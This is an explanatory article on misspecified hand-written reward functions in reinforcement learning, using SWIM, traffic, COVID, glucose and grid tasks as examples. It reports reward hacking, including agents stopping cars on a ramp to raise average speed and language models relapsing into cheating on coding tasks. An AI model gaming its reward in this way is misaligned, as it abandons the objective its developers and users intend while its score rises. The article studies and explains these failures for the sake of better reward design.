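# Misspecified hand-written reward functions in systems that learn during operation

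## Learning from hand-written rewards in a running system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In many applications, engineers hand-write the rule that produces this number, called the reward function. If the rule measures the wrong thing, the reward function is misspecified, and the program learns the wrong behaviour even as its score rises. This is awkward in software that keeps learning while people use it, because the wrong behaviour appears in the live service and there is no finished version to test beforehand.

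### States, actions and returns

At each step, the learning program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. For an agent that runs a website, the state might be the current traffic and response time, and one possible action is to start another server. A policy is the learned rule that selects an action in each state. The reward function turns what happened at one step into a number. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions.

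The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write the return of a trajectory $\tau$ as

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that discounting is equivalent to a process that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The agent therefore in effect looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is ten steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred for $\gamma = 0.99$. The choice of $\gamma$ can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an action gives a reward of $-1$ now and $1.5$ three steps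 later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the later reward is worth 1.09 now, which outweighs the loss, but with $\gamma = 0.8$ it is worth 0.77, which does not.

An action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G(\tau) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right]$$

Many algorithms learn estimates of these values and usually take the action with the highest estimate, occasionally trying a random action to discover alternatives. To improve an estimate, the algorithm moves it towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The reward is the only evidence in this calculation of what is good or bad. An error in the reward function therefore passes into the action values and then into the policy, and further experience does not remove it.

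Early systems kept action values in a table, which does not work when the state includes continuous quantities such as response time. Newer systems instead use a neural network to estimate the values (deep reinforcement learning), but nobody can tell from the network's parameters why one action got a higher value than another.

### Why developers let a system learn in operation

Some of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning involve no learning during operation. A survey by Gazi and colleagues cites the agent that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator. The agent learned entirely in simulation and then raced with a fixed policy. This was possible because the simulator allowed almost unlimited practice and the task stayed essentially the same from race to race. Systems that deal with people seldom have either advantage. One of the survey's main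 examples is a phone app that uses signals such as heart rate or reported stress to decide when to send a health prompt. Its next users differ from earlier trial participants, and the technology around them changes within a few years. Online learning can adjust to these differences, but only within limits, because a user who receives too many badly timed prompts may delete the app.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor converts users' responses to its coding model Composer into reward signals and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. They say Cursor learns from real users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

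Software engineers have faced an older version of the problem in self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration at run time in response to their environment. Developers traditionally build these systems by writing adaptation rules. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a web application that has to answer within 500 milliseconds. A developer writes a rule that turns off the search feature above 1,000 concurrent users. The rule relies on an estimate of how much computing power search uses, and if the estimate is wrong, the site stays slow even with search turned off. Even ten features that can be turned on or off independently make 1,024 configurations, each of which may behave differently at each level of traffic.

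*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) uses the term "design time uncertainty" for two gaps in developers' knowledge. Developers cannot anticipate every state of the environment, and they do not know the precise effect of each adaptation. For example, they may know that more features make the system slower, but not by how much. Online reinforcement learning fills both gaps with experience from the live system, where the agent acts and the software computes each reward from monitoring data.

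In the standard model of a self-adaptive system, a managing system adapts a managed system. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a systematic literature review, uses this distinction. The managing system runs a feedback loop, known as MAPE-K, whose monitor, analyse, plan and execute functions draw on shared knowledge. In the version that Feit and colleagues use, the agent's action selection replaces analysis and planning, and the learned policy replaces the knowledge base. Monitoring supplies the state and the data for the reward. Execution carries out the chosen adaptation, or leaves the system alone if the policy selects no change.

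A drawback of learning this way is that the agent's experiments affect real users. Metzger and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent that tries switching on every optional feature may use up the system's resources and slow it down for everyone. Even so, reinforcement learning is among the most widely used machine learning techniques for adaptation, with applications that include data centre cooling and drone navigation, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026).

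### What remains for the developer to write

Developers of a system that learns during operation don't have to write its adaptation rules, but they still have to write its reward function. Feit and colleagues build their paper on this point. They write that online reinforcement learning "does not completely eliminate manual development effort" and that the remaining effort is a potential source of human error. The developer no longer has to decide what a website should do at 1,000 users, but must decide how much revenue a given delay is worth, which is harder to be sure of. A mistake in the reward function can also affect more of the system's behavior, because it can influence the policy in any state, whereas a bad adaptation rule affects only the situation it covers.

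Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, locate much of the difficulty in the balance between goals. Developers may derive the reward from a utility function, a formula that weighs several conflicting goals against one another, and it is hard to make such a formula reflect the trade-off that people actually want. Even a very short reward contains a judgement of this kind. In a simulated bike-sharing system, Gajcin and colleagues train an agent to move bikes between five stations with the reward

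$$R = -100 \cdot \text{shortage} - 0.01 \cdot n$$

where $n$ measures the bikes transferred. One unit of shortage weighs as much as 10,000 units of transfer. Since the agent can move at most ten bikes at a time, transport hardly counts. That may be fine for a demonstration, and Gajcin and colleagues wanted only a sensible policy to explain. A company that pays for the vans and drivers might choose another ratio.

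### The running example: SWIM

SWIM is a simulated web application that researchers use to compare methods of self-adaptation. Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan explain in *SWIM* that experiments on real web servers are expensive, slow and impossible to repeat under exactly the same conditions. The application simulates 18 hours of traffic, with 29 million requests on 60 servers, in five minutes on a laptop. That speed suits reinforcement learning, because the agent that Feit and colleagues connected to SWIM needed more than 20,000 steps before its behaviour first settled. They drove the simulation with recorded real-world traffic, so their results come from a close imitation of a live service rather than one with customers.

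The agent observes quantities such as the rate of incoming requests, the throughput and the response time. It can add or remove a server, raise or lower a setting called the dimmer, or do nothing. The dimmer, a number between 0 and 1, sets the proportion of requests that the site answers with optional content such as product recommendations. This content earns money but uses computing power. Lowering the dimmer speeds up the site immediately, while a new server has to boot before it helps.

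Feit and colleagues define the reward as a weighted sum of three terms:

$$R_{\text{total}} = 4\,R_{\text{satisfaction}} + 2\,R_{\text{revenue}} + 1\,R_{\text{cost}}$$

User satisfaction depends on the average latency $x$:

$$R_{\text{satisfaction}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & x \le 0.02 \\[2pt] 0.5 - \dfrac{x-0.02}{0.98} & 0.02 < x < 1 \\[6pt] -0.5 - \dfrac{x-1}{20} & x \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

The other two terms are

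$$R_{\text{revenue}} = \Delta \cdot \lambda \cdot \left(d\,R_O + (1-d)\,R_M\right), \qquad R_{\text{cost}} = -\,\Delta \cdot k \cdot s$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of a time step, $\lambda$ the average arrival rate of requests, $d$ the dimmer value, $s$ the number of servers in use and $k$ the cost of one server per unit of time. $R_O$ is the reward for a request with optional content and $R_M$ the reward for a request without it.

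Every action except doing nothing also carries a penalty of 0.1, which accounts for the computing overhead of a change and discourages the agent from constantly switching back and forth. A separate fixed penalty discourages illegal actions.

The shape of the satisfaction term matters as much as its weight. The term falls from 0.5 to −0.5 as latency rises from 0.02 to 1, then falls about twenty times more slowly, reaching −1 at a latency of 11. With the weight of 4 included, an extra 0.1 of latency lowers the reward by about 0.41 on a fast site and 0.02 on a slow one. Removing a server adds the same amount of reward in both cases. So the worse the site performs, the less reward the agent loses by letting it deteriorate further.

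How much each reward term matters depends on both its weight and its range. Revenue grows with traffic and cost grows with the number of servers, while satisfaction can never exceed 0.5, so the weights 4, 2 and 1 do not mean that satisfaction counts for twice as much as revenue. Feit and colleagues found the weights by experiment. Their first criterion was that no term should dominate the others, because their explanation method, XRL-DINE, relies on a real trade-off between the terms. Their second was closeness to the original utility function.

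That original function comes from *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation*, by Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues, and it ranks the goals strictly. The site must keep its average response time under a threshold. Subject to that, it should serve as much optional content as possible, and only then should it save on servers. Suppose two configurations meet the threshold with equal latency, one using ten servers to serve all optional content and the other using eight servers to serve 80 per cent of it. The ten-server configuration always ranks higher under the strict ranking, but the eight-server one scores higher under the weighted sum whenever traffic is light enough that $\lambda$ is below $5k/(R_O - R_M)$. Whether this counts as a fault in the reward depends on whether someone wants the strict ranking or is content to drop a few recommendations when traffic is light.

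### Misspecification as a wrong ordering

Whether a reward function is misspecified thus depends on the intended objective, meaning what the developers and other affected people want the system to achieve, written down or not. To compare the two, both have to take the same form, and a ranking of behaviour serves the purpose. As Muslimani and colleagues set out, a reward function and a discount factor together put all trajectories from the same starting state in order:

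$$\tau_A \succsim \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) \ge G(\tau_B)$$

A reward function is misspecified if it gives a worse trajectory a higher return than a better one. When outcomes are random, the comparison uses expected returns. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly treats goals as preferences between possible histories of what the designer observes, and takes a reward to express a goal when both rank policies the same way.

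Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the ordering with a self-driving car. Safe arrival has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above a parked car, though hardly anyone would choose it. The reward correctly ranks a crash last, so someone who checked only the three simple outcomes would find nothing wrong. The parked car would rank above the reckless one only if a crash had a return below −90.

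Under this definition, the size of the rewards does not matter as long as their order is right. Doubling every reward in SWIM, including the penalties, would change nothing. The definition also means that a reward function can be misspecified before any agent has exploited it. Misspecification can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the intended objective. If the order is wrong only in rare situations, the system can run well for a long time.

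The 2017 utility function contained an error of this sort. When the response time exceeds the threshold, the function's value depends on neither the number of servers nor the dimmer, so all overloaded configurations score the same. Moreno and colleagues saw that their program might pick the one with the fewest servers to save money. Removing servers from an overloaded site makes the backlog grow faster and recovery less likely. They wrote an exception by hand that favours the most servers and a lower dimmer during an overload. Their program plans ahead with a model and does not learn, which may have made the problem easier to spot because the developers could reason about what it would choose. A learning agent with the same function would have had to experience an overload before the problem showed up in its behaviour.

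An agent can also behave badly under a correct reward because it has failed to learn. It may have had too little experience, or the algorithm may not suit the task. In either case its return is low, and more training or a better algorithm may help.

A subtler failure is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. The usual example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a video game agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the coin was moved, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran to the old spot. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic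 Risks* (2025) notes that reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization can occur in the same system.

The return helps to distinguish a learning failure from a misspecified reward. The agent that runs past the coin loses reward, so if it is still learning, it has a chance to correct itself. Under a misspecified reward, the bad behaviour earns more reward, so continued learning reinforces it. Suppose a SWIM agent switches off all recommendations in moderate traffic and the owner objects. If a simple rule that leaves them on would have earned a higher return, the problem is in the learning, perhaps because the agent has never met similar traffic. If no alternative would have earned more, the agent has learned its task correctly and the owner's objection is to the reward function.

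## Wrong measurements, missing terms and wrong weights

A developer who writes a reward function decides which goals to include, how to measure each one, over what period and area to measure it, and how much weight to give it. A mistake in any of these decisions, or in the code that computes the reward, can give a worse behaviour a higher reward than a better one.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort such mistakes into three types, using road traffic as an example. Suppose a city wants short commutes, and gentle acceleration to limit carbon emissions. In misweighting, the reward includes the right goals but gives one of them the wrong importance, for example by penalizing acceleration too little. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to represent a goal, such as average speed instead of commute time. A scope error measures too small an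 area or too short a time. For example, if the city monitors speed only on highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

The types overlap. Leaving out a goal has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but Pan and colleagues count the omission as an ontological error. Distinguishing the types is useful mainly because they need different repairs. A developer can fix a misweighting by changing a weight, while the other two errors usually require new measurements.

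### The measured quantity

A reward can use only what the monitoring software records, which is often a stand-in for what people care about. Pan and colleagues give the example of a recommender system whose owners want satisfied users but measure clicks or viewing time.

SWIM, the simulated web application, has a less obvious stand-in. Feit and colleagues define its revenue term using the rate at which requests arrive, but a site earns revenue only from requests it answers. In normal operation this makes little difference, because the site answers about as many requests as it receives. During an overload, visitors may give up before the page loads, but the reward still includes revenue from them, even the extra for recommendations they never saw. SWIM also reports throughput, which would be a better basis for the revenue term.

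The satisfaction term uses average latency, which can hide long waits for some visitors. The average is half a second if every request takes half a second, but also if 95 per cent of requests take 0.02 seconds and the other 5 per cent take 9.62 seconds. The agent receives the same reward in both cases.

### Missing and overlapping terms

An agent has no incentive to seek or avoid an outcome that its reward leaves out, unless the outcome affects something the reward includes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows how long a complete list of outcomes can get for a self-driving car: progress to the destination, driving time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel consumption, vehicle wear, passenger comfort and effects on everyone outside the car. The people with a stake range from passengers and pedestrians to manufacturers and regulators, and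 how much each group's interests should count may vary by region. The designer has to measure all of this and combine it into one number.

SWIM's reward has no term for failed requests. If the monitoring software leaves these requests out of the average latency, an overload that makes the slowest requests fail could raise the satisfaction score.

The opposite mistake is to count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues treat redundant terms as a warning sign, since an outcome that appears in two terms has more influence than either weight alone would give it. In SWIM, the penalty for changing the configuration is similarly counted more than once. Feit and colleagues divide the reward into three reward channels, named parts whose action values the system learns separately, and apply the penalty of 0.1 to each. One change therefore lowers the reward by 0.3 in total, or by 0.7 if the channel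 weights of 4, 2 and 1 also apply to the penalty. On a site with a latency between 0.02 and 1 second, a penalty of 0.1 is equivalent to about 0.02 seconds of latency, and 0.7 to about 0.17 seconds. A developer who considers only the 0.1 penalty would underestimate how strongly the reward discourages changes.

Correcting one mistake can introduce another. If SWIM's revenue term were changed to count only answered requests, a slow site would lose both satisfaction and revenue. This would count the same loss twice if satisfaction was in the reward only to represent lost sales, but not if the owner also cares about annoyed visitors who stay and buy.

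### Weights and units

SWIM's satisfaction term falls by 1.0 as latency rises from 0.02 to 1 second, but by only 0.2 from 1 to 5 seconds. The term has a weight of 4, so the slowdown from 1 to 5 seconds lowers the reward by 0.8 per step. On a site that already takes a second to respond, any saving worth more than 0.8 per step therefore outweighs the penalty for making visitors wait five times as long.

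Suppose each server costs 0.3 per step and removing three of them raises latency from 1 to 5 seconds. The agent saves 0.9 and loses 0.8, so it gains 0.1 at every step, apart from the one-off penalties for the changes. On a fast site, the same saving would not be worthwhile if it added more than about 0.22 seconds. These figures apply the published formula to an invented server price. Feit and colleagues did not report such a fault, and the satisfaction formula comes with SWIM. An owner might even defend the formula by arguing that most of the harm is done once a page takes a second. An owner who considers a five-second site unusable would need a steeper penalty above one second. Raising the weight on satisfaction would be a clumsy way to get it, because the agent would also spend more on sites that are already fast.

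Using the wrong units can upset the balance just as badly. The satisfaction formula takes latency in seconds. If a developer passed it milliseconds, almost every measurement would fall in the part of the formula meant for very slow sites, and an extra 100 milliseconds would lower the reward by 20 instead of about 0.41. The agent would then add servers at almost any price. A test of the satisfaction term alone could miss the mistake, because the formula would still give a faster site a higher score than a slower one.

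Some errors arise when developers rescale rewards to make learning easier. A common technique, clipping, cuts rewards off at a fixed limit. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes faults planted in several environments, including Treasure Grid, which contains small and large treasures. In one fault, clipping made the two kinds of treasure worth the same. In another, cutting the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5 made it reasonable for the agent to stay near the small ones.

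An example with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ shows how much this second change matters. Suppose a small treasure is worth 1 and is available immediately. A large treasure worth 10 is the better choice if it is up to 21 steps away, since $10 \times 0.9^{21}$ is about 1.09. If the large treasure is worth only 1.5, it is the better choice only up to three steps away. It still has the higher reward, so someone who reads the list of rewards would see nothing wrong with their order.

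### The time and area covered

A reward calculated from a single moment can miss harm that builds up over time. The same experimenters planted such a fault in a simulation of data centre cooling. An agent could make the temperature settings oscillate, which would keep energy use low at each instant but break temperature limits that apply over several steps. In a traffic light simulation, rapidly alternating signals increased the number of cars passing per second but lengthened the queues.

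The discount factor limits the time covered in a less visible way. In SWIM, a new server costs money from the start but helps only after it has booted. Suppose the server costs $c$ per step, takes $b$ steps to boot and then brings a benefit of $B$ per step for as long as it runs. Over a long period, the discounted cost is $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the discounted benefit is $\gamma^{b}B/(1-\gamma)$, so adding the server pays only if

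$$B > \frac{c}{\gamma^{b}}$$

With a boot time of three steps, the benefit per step has to be 1.37 times the cost when $\gamma = 0.9$ and eight times the cost when $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent with the lower discount factor may keep recommendations switched off when a new server would be the better investment, even though every term and weight in the reward is right.

Measuring the reward over too small an area causes a similar problem. A sensor on one stretch of road cannot detect a queue elsewhere, so the agent is not penalized for moving cars out of the sensor's range. Pan and colleagues included such a reward in their experiments.

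### The 2022 experiments

Pan and colleagues studied when a wrong reward causes harm and whether a more capable agent causes more. They wrote nine faulty rewards, which they call proxy rewards, for four simulated tasks. For each proxy, they also wrote a "true reward" to represent the intended objective. They trained the agents on the proxy and used the true reward only to judge the result.

In the traffic task, the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. The COVID task uses a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections. It can then tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions, which have five levels. In the glucose task, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with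 type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, which differed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Type | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
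|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
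| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. In four of the five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to rank the types of error by danger, but they show that an agent can learn acceptable behaviour from a faulty reward.

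The clearest abrupt drop occurred at the highway merge, when the reward measured average speed instead of commute time. Agents with small networks let their cars join the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose twenty cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and another car merges and travels with them at 28. The average speed is then 28. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other twenty stay at 30 and the average is about 28.6, so the reward is higher even though one driver never arrives. A gradual trend among the smaller networks would not have helped anyone predict this, because stopping on the ramp is a different strategy from merging more carefully.

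The COVID agents changed their strategy too. Those with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions may cause unrest when the public sees few signs of illness. A public health official might well prefer the larger network's policy. The true reward is also a formula that someone wrote, so the experiment can show only that it disagrees with the reward used in training.

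This is even clearer in the glucose task. The agents with larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. They made expected cost the true reward, on behalf of a patient who cannot afford that treatment. Later researchers reversed the roles and treated the cost formula as the misspecified reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses expected patient cost as the proxy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the task as putting the patient's health first.

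Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply bad measures of the intended objective. They ran agents from early and late in training 30 times each and compared the proxy and intended rewards across the runs. The two rewards were positively correlated in most cases where the agent went wrong. Among the environments tested this way, the correlation was negative only in the merge task with speed in place of commute time. A developer who accepted a reward because it usually tracks the intended objective could therefore still get a harmful policy. The correlation was also lower for the trained agents than for the early ones, which fits the idea that training leads an agent towards situations where the two rewards differ.

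Besides network size, training length, precision of control and the quality of the agent's information also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly.

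### What later work changes

These networks were very small by the standards of 2026. In the merge task, the policy that Pan and colleagues trusted as a safe reference had a single hidden layer of four units. But researchers still use the tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations as a benchmark, and also describes cars that block the ramp to raise average speed. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the traffic proxy combines speed, acceleration and the distance between cars with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1.

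More capable agents do not always exploit a faulty reward more. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained language models on tasks that they could either solve honestly or cheat on. After a period of honest solving, some models went back to cheating. On easier tasks, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which found fewer correct solutions, relapsed. Limiting how many correct solutions counted in each update made both models relapse sooner. The model that was better at the task cheated less because it could earn reward by solving honestly. Greater capability does harm when it helps an agent exploit the error more than it helps with the task. At the highway merge, the larger networks could gain little more reward by merging well but much more by not merging.

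### Errors in the code

A correct formula can still reach the agent as a wrong number. The best-known case happened at OpenAI, whose researchers describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to continue stories in a positive tone. The reward $r$ came from a second model trained on human ratings, so it was not hand-written, but the code around it was. This code also subtracted a penalty, KL, for text that differed too much from the original model's. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward and also the sign of the penalty. In effect, the program maximised the second of these expressions instead of the first:

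$$r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad -r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to recognise. Because the penalty still favoured natural language, the model wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible by the raters' standards. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the start of the story. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. People were rating the model's output throughout, but they had no way to stop the run. The researchers later suggested giving them one, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

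A sign error in SWIM could be harder to notice. If a developer forgot the minus sign in the cost term, the agent would earn reward for running servers and would add as many as it could. Latency would fall and satisfaction would rise, so the error would show up only in the server bill.

Missing data can also produce wrong rewards. Suppose a SWIM site is so overloaded that it answers no requests during a step. It then has no average latency, and if the program records zero instead, the satisfaction formula returns its maximum of 0.5. A similar problem has occurred with coding agents, whose reward usually comes from a program that runs tests on the agent's code. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that a failure to set up the test environment could look like a reward of zero, as though the agent had failed, and now reports such failures separately. It also found that in 2.5 per cent of cases the grading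 program applied the reference solution itself, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done.

Reward errors in the agent's favour seem to be more dangerous than errors against it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a finding by Egashira and colleagues that systematically rejecting correct solutions mainly delays learning, whereas systematically accepting wrong ones can make learning stall or collapse.

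Even a correctly computed reward can change on its way to the learning program. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists bugs of this kind in two widely used libraries. RLlib gave some agents a reward of 0 instead of the real one, and Tianshou dropped rewards earned while an opponent was moving. Neither bug caused an error message. Similar mistakes could happen in SWIM, because Feit and colleagues had to modify the standard connection between agent and environment, which normally carries one reward per step, to carry one for each channel. If a programmer mixed up two channels, the weights would apply to the wrong goals.

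To test whether such faults would be noticed, Gou and Lu introduced them into four simulated control tasks. They altered rewards, observations and actions, from a single value to all of them. When they altered up to a tenth of the values, a check that the agent's score had risen enough during training caught at most one faulty run in ten. The most misleading result came from replacing every reward with zero. In two of the tasks, zero is the best possible return, so the training log showed a perfect score. In one of these, balancing a pendulum, the agents' real scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

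However, of 728 faulty runs that passed both of Gou and Lu's checks on the scores, 723 produced agents that did about as well as agents trained without a fault, or better. To catch such faults, Gou and Lu propose keeping a record on each side of the connection and comparing the two step by step. In the three tasks where they tried this, it caught every fault planted in the connection. It would not catch the missing minus sign in SWIM's cost term if the environment computes the reward, because both records would contain the same wrong number.

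### How common reward faults are

Studies of real bugs disagree about what share involves the reward, largely because they define bugs differently. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) examined 761 posts and issue reports from the programming forum Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub, and identified 27 faults of 11 types, none in the reward function. When they showed the list to 19 developers and researchers, three brought up how to define the problem, including its reward function and evaluation metrics. Nikanjam and colleagues replied that these matters were not directly related to faults in programs.

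Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) reached a different result in *μPRL*, which draws on 2,787 posts and reports. They focused on engineers who use existing learning libraries, so they left out mistakes that occur only when people write the algorithms themselves. Eight of their 48 types of fault, or one in six, concern the reward function, though this share counts rare and common types equally. The eight include badly chosen weights, rewards that do not cover everything the agent might do, missing or unnecessary rescaling, a poor discount factor, and a fault in reward shaping, which adds reward to speed up learning.

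Developers report reward problems more often than these counts suggest. Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, surveyed 65 practitioners. Of these, 86 per cent had run into difficulties with the reward, more than with any other part of the work, and about two thirds of those affected called the difficulties major or critical. The survey asked about challenges in general, so the figure includes people who struggled to write a reward as well as people who wrote a wrong one. Forum posts, by contrast, undercount wrong rewards, because developers ask for help when an agent fails to learn but see no reason to ask when it learns the wrong thing and its score is rising.

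## How designers misjudge the effect of a reward

Developers tend to use a reward to rate how good the present moment is, but a learning algorithm looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward. A reward function can therefore rank single moments sensibly and still give the highest total to behaviour that nobody wants. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports this mistake among people who had studied reinforcement learning, on a task small enough to check by hand.

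### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task takes place on a small grid with some internal walls, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and at each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but works only at the food and only while the agent is not thirsty. Drinking at the water relieves thirst, but thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. The intended objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A good agent goes to the water when thirsty, and otherwise goes to the food and keeps eating.

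The designer chooses four numbers for the reward function, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The plain version gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, so the undiscounted return is the number of steps without hunger. Participant P25 in the study chose different numbers.

| State of the agent | Plain reward | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
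| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

P25 reasoned aloud that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and that avoiding thirst is better than avoiding hunger. This ranking makes some sense moment by moment, because an agent that is not thirsty can go and eat. But the best policy under P25's reward is to drink forever and never eat.

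To see why, ignore discounting and suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on a grid of four squares by four. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry. If thirst can return even on a step when the agent drinks, it is thirsty on one step in ten, and its average reward per step is

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times (-1.0) = 0.17$$

An agent that sets out for the food has a probability of $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, of arriving without becoming thirsty. Otherwise it has to turn back, and it loses 1 at every step until it drinks again.

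Even a successful trip to the food earns less than staying at the water. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the walk there, then 9 from eating for an average of nine steps before thirst returns. It loses 0.35 on the step when thirst returns and 9 on the thirsty walk back. The trip earns 2.35 in 28 steps, whereas staying at the water would have earned 4.76. Leaving the food earlier does not help enough to change the result. Once failed trips are included, an agent that goes back and forth averages about −0.09 per step. It would be free of hunger for roughly 45 of its 200 steps, but its return would be lower than if it never ate.

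The obvious repair, removing the 0.3 reward for being hungry but not thirsty, would not be enough in this layout, because drinking forever would then average −0.1 per step and going back and forth about −0.2. The penalty of 1 for being both hungry and thirsty contributes more to the problem, because it lowers the return from every walk the agent takes while thirsty and so discourages it from leaving the water. If P25 had kept the 0.3 reward and dropped this penalty, going back and forth would have averaged slightly more than drinking forever, at about 0.31 per step against 0.27.

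### The sessions with 30 experts

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities and gave each an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings, and talked about what they were doing. They could watch a trained agent move and see a graph of its true performance, so they did not have to rely on the return from their own reward. Those with the ten best agents earned an extra $10.

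The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and counting that policy's steps without hunger. They compared this count with that of the best policy under the plain reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when the two were in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of the participants wrote a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. The check used each participant's own discount factor, so a poor choice of discount factor may account for some of the failures.

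Participant P23's reward shows why the layout matters. P23 gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having either problem alone and 1 for having neither. By the same arithmetic as before, drinking forever averages about 0.45 per step. Going back and forth between food and water averages 0.61 if they are three steps apart but only 0.38 if they are nine apart. A designer who tested this reward with the food close to the water would see the agent behave perfectly. The software moved the food and water each time a participant trained an agent, but participants tried only 4.1 different rewards on average, so most of them saw few layouts. Developers of a live system have a similar problem if they choose a reward during a quiet month.

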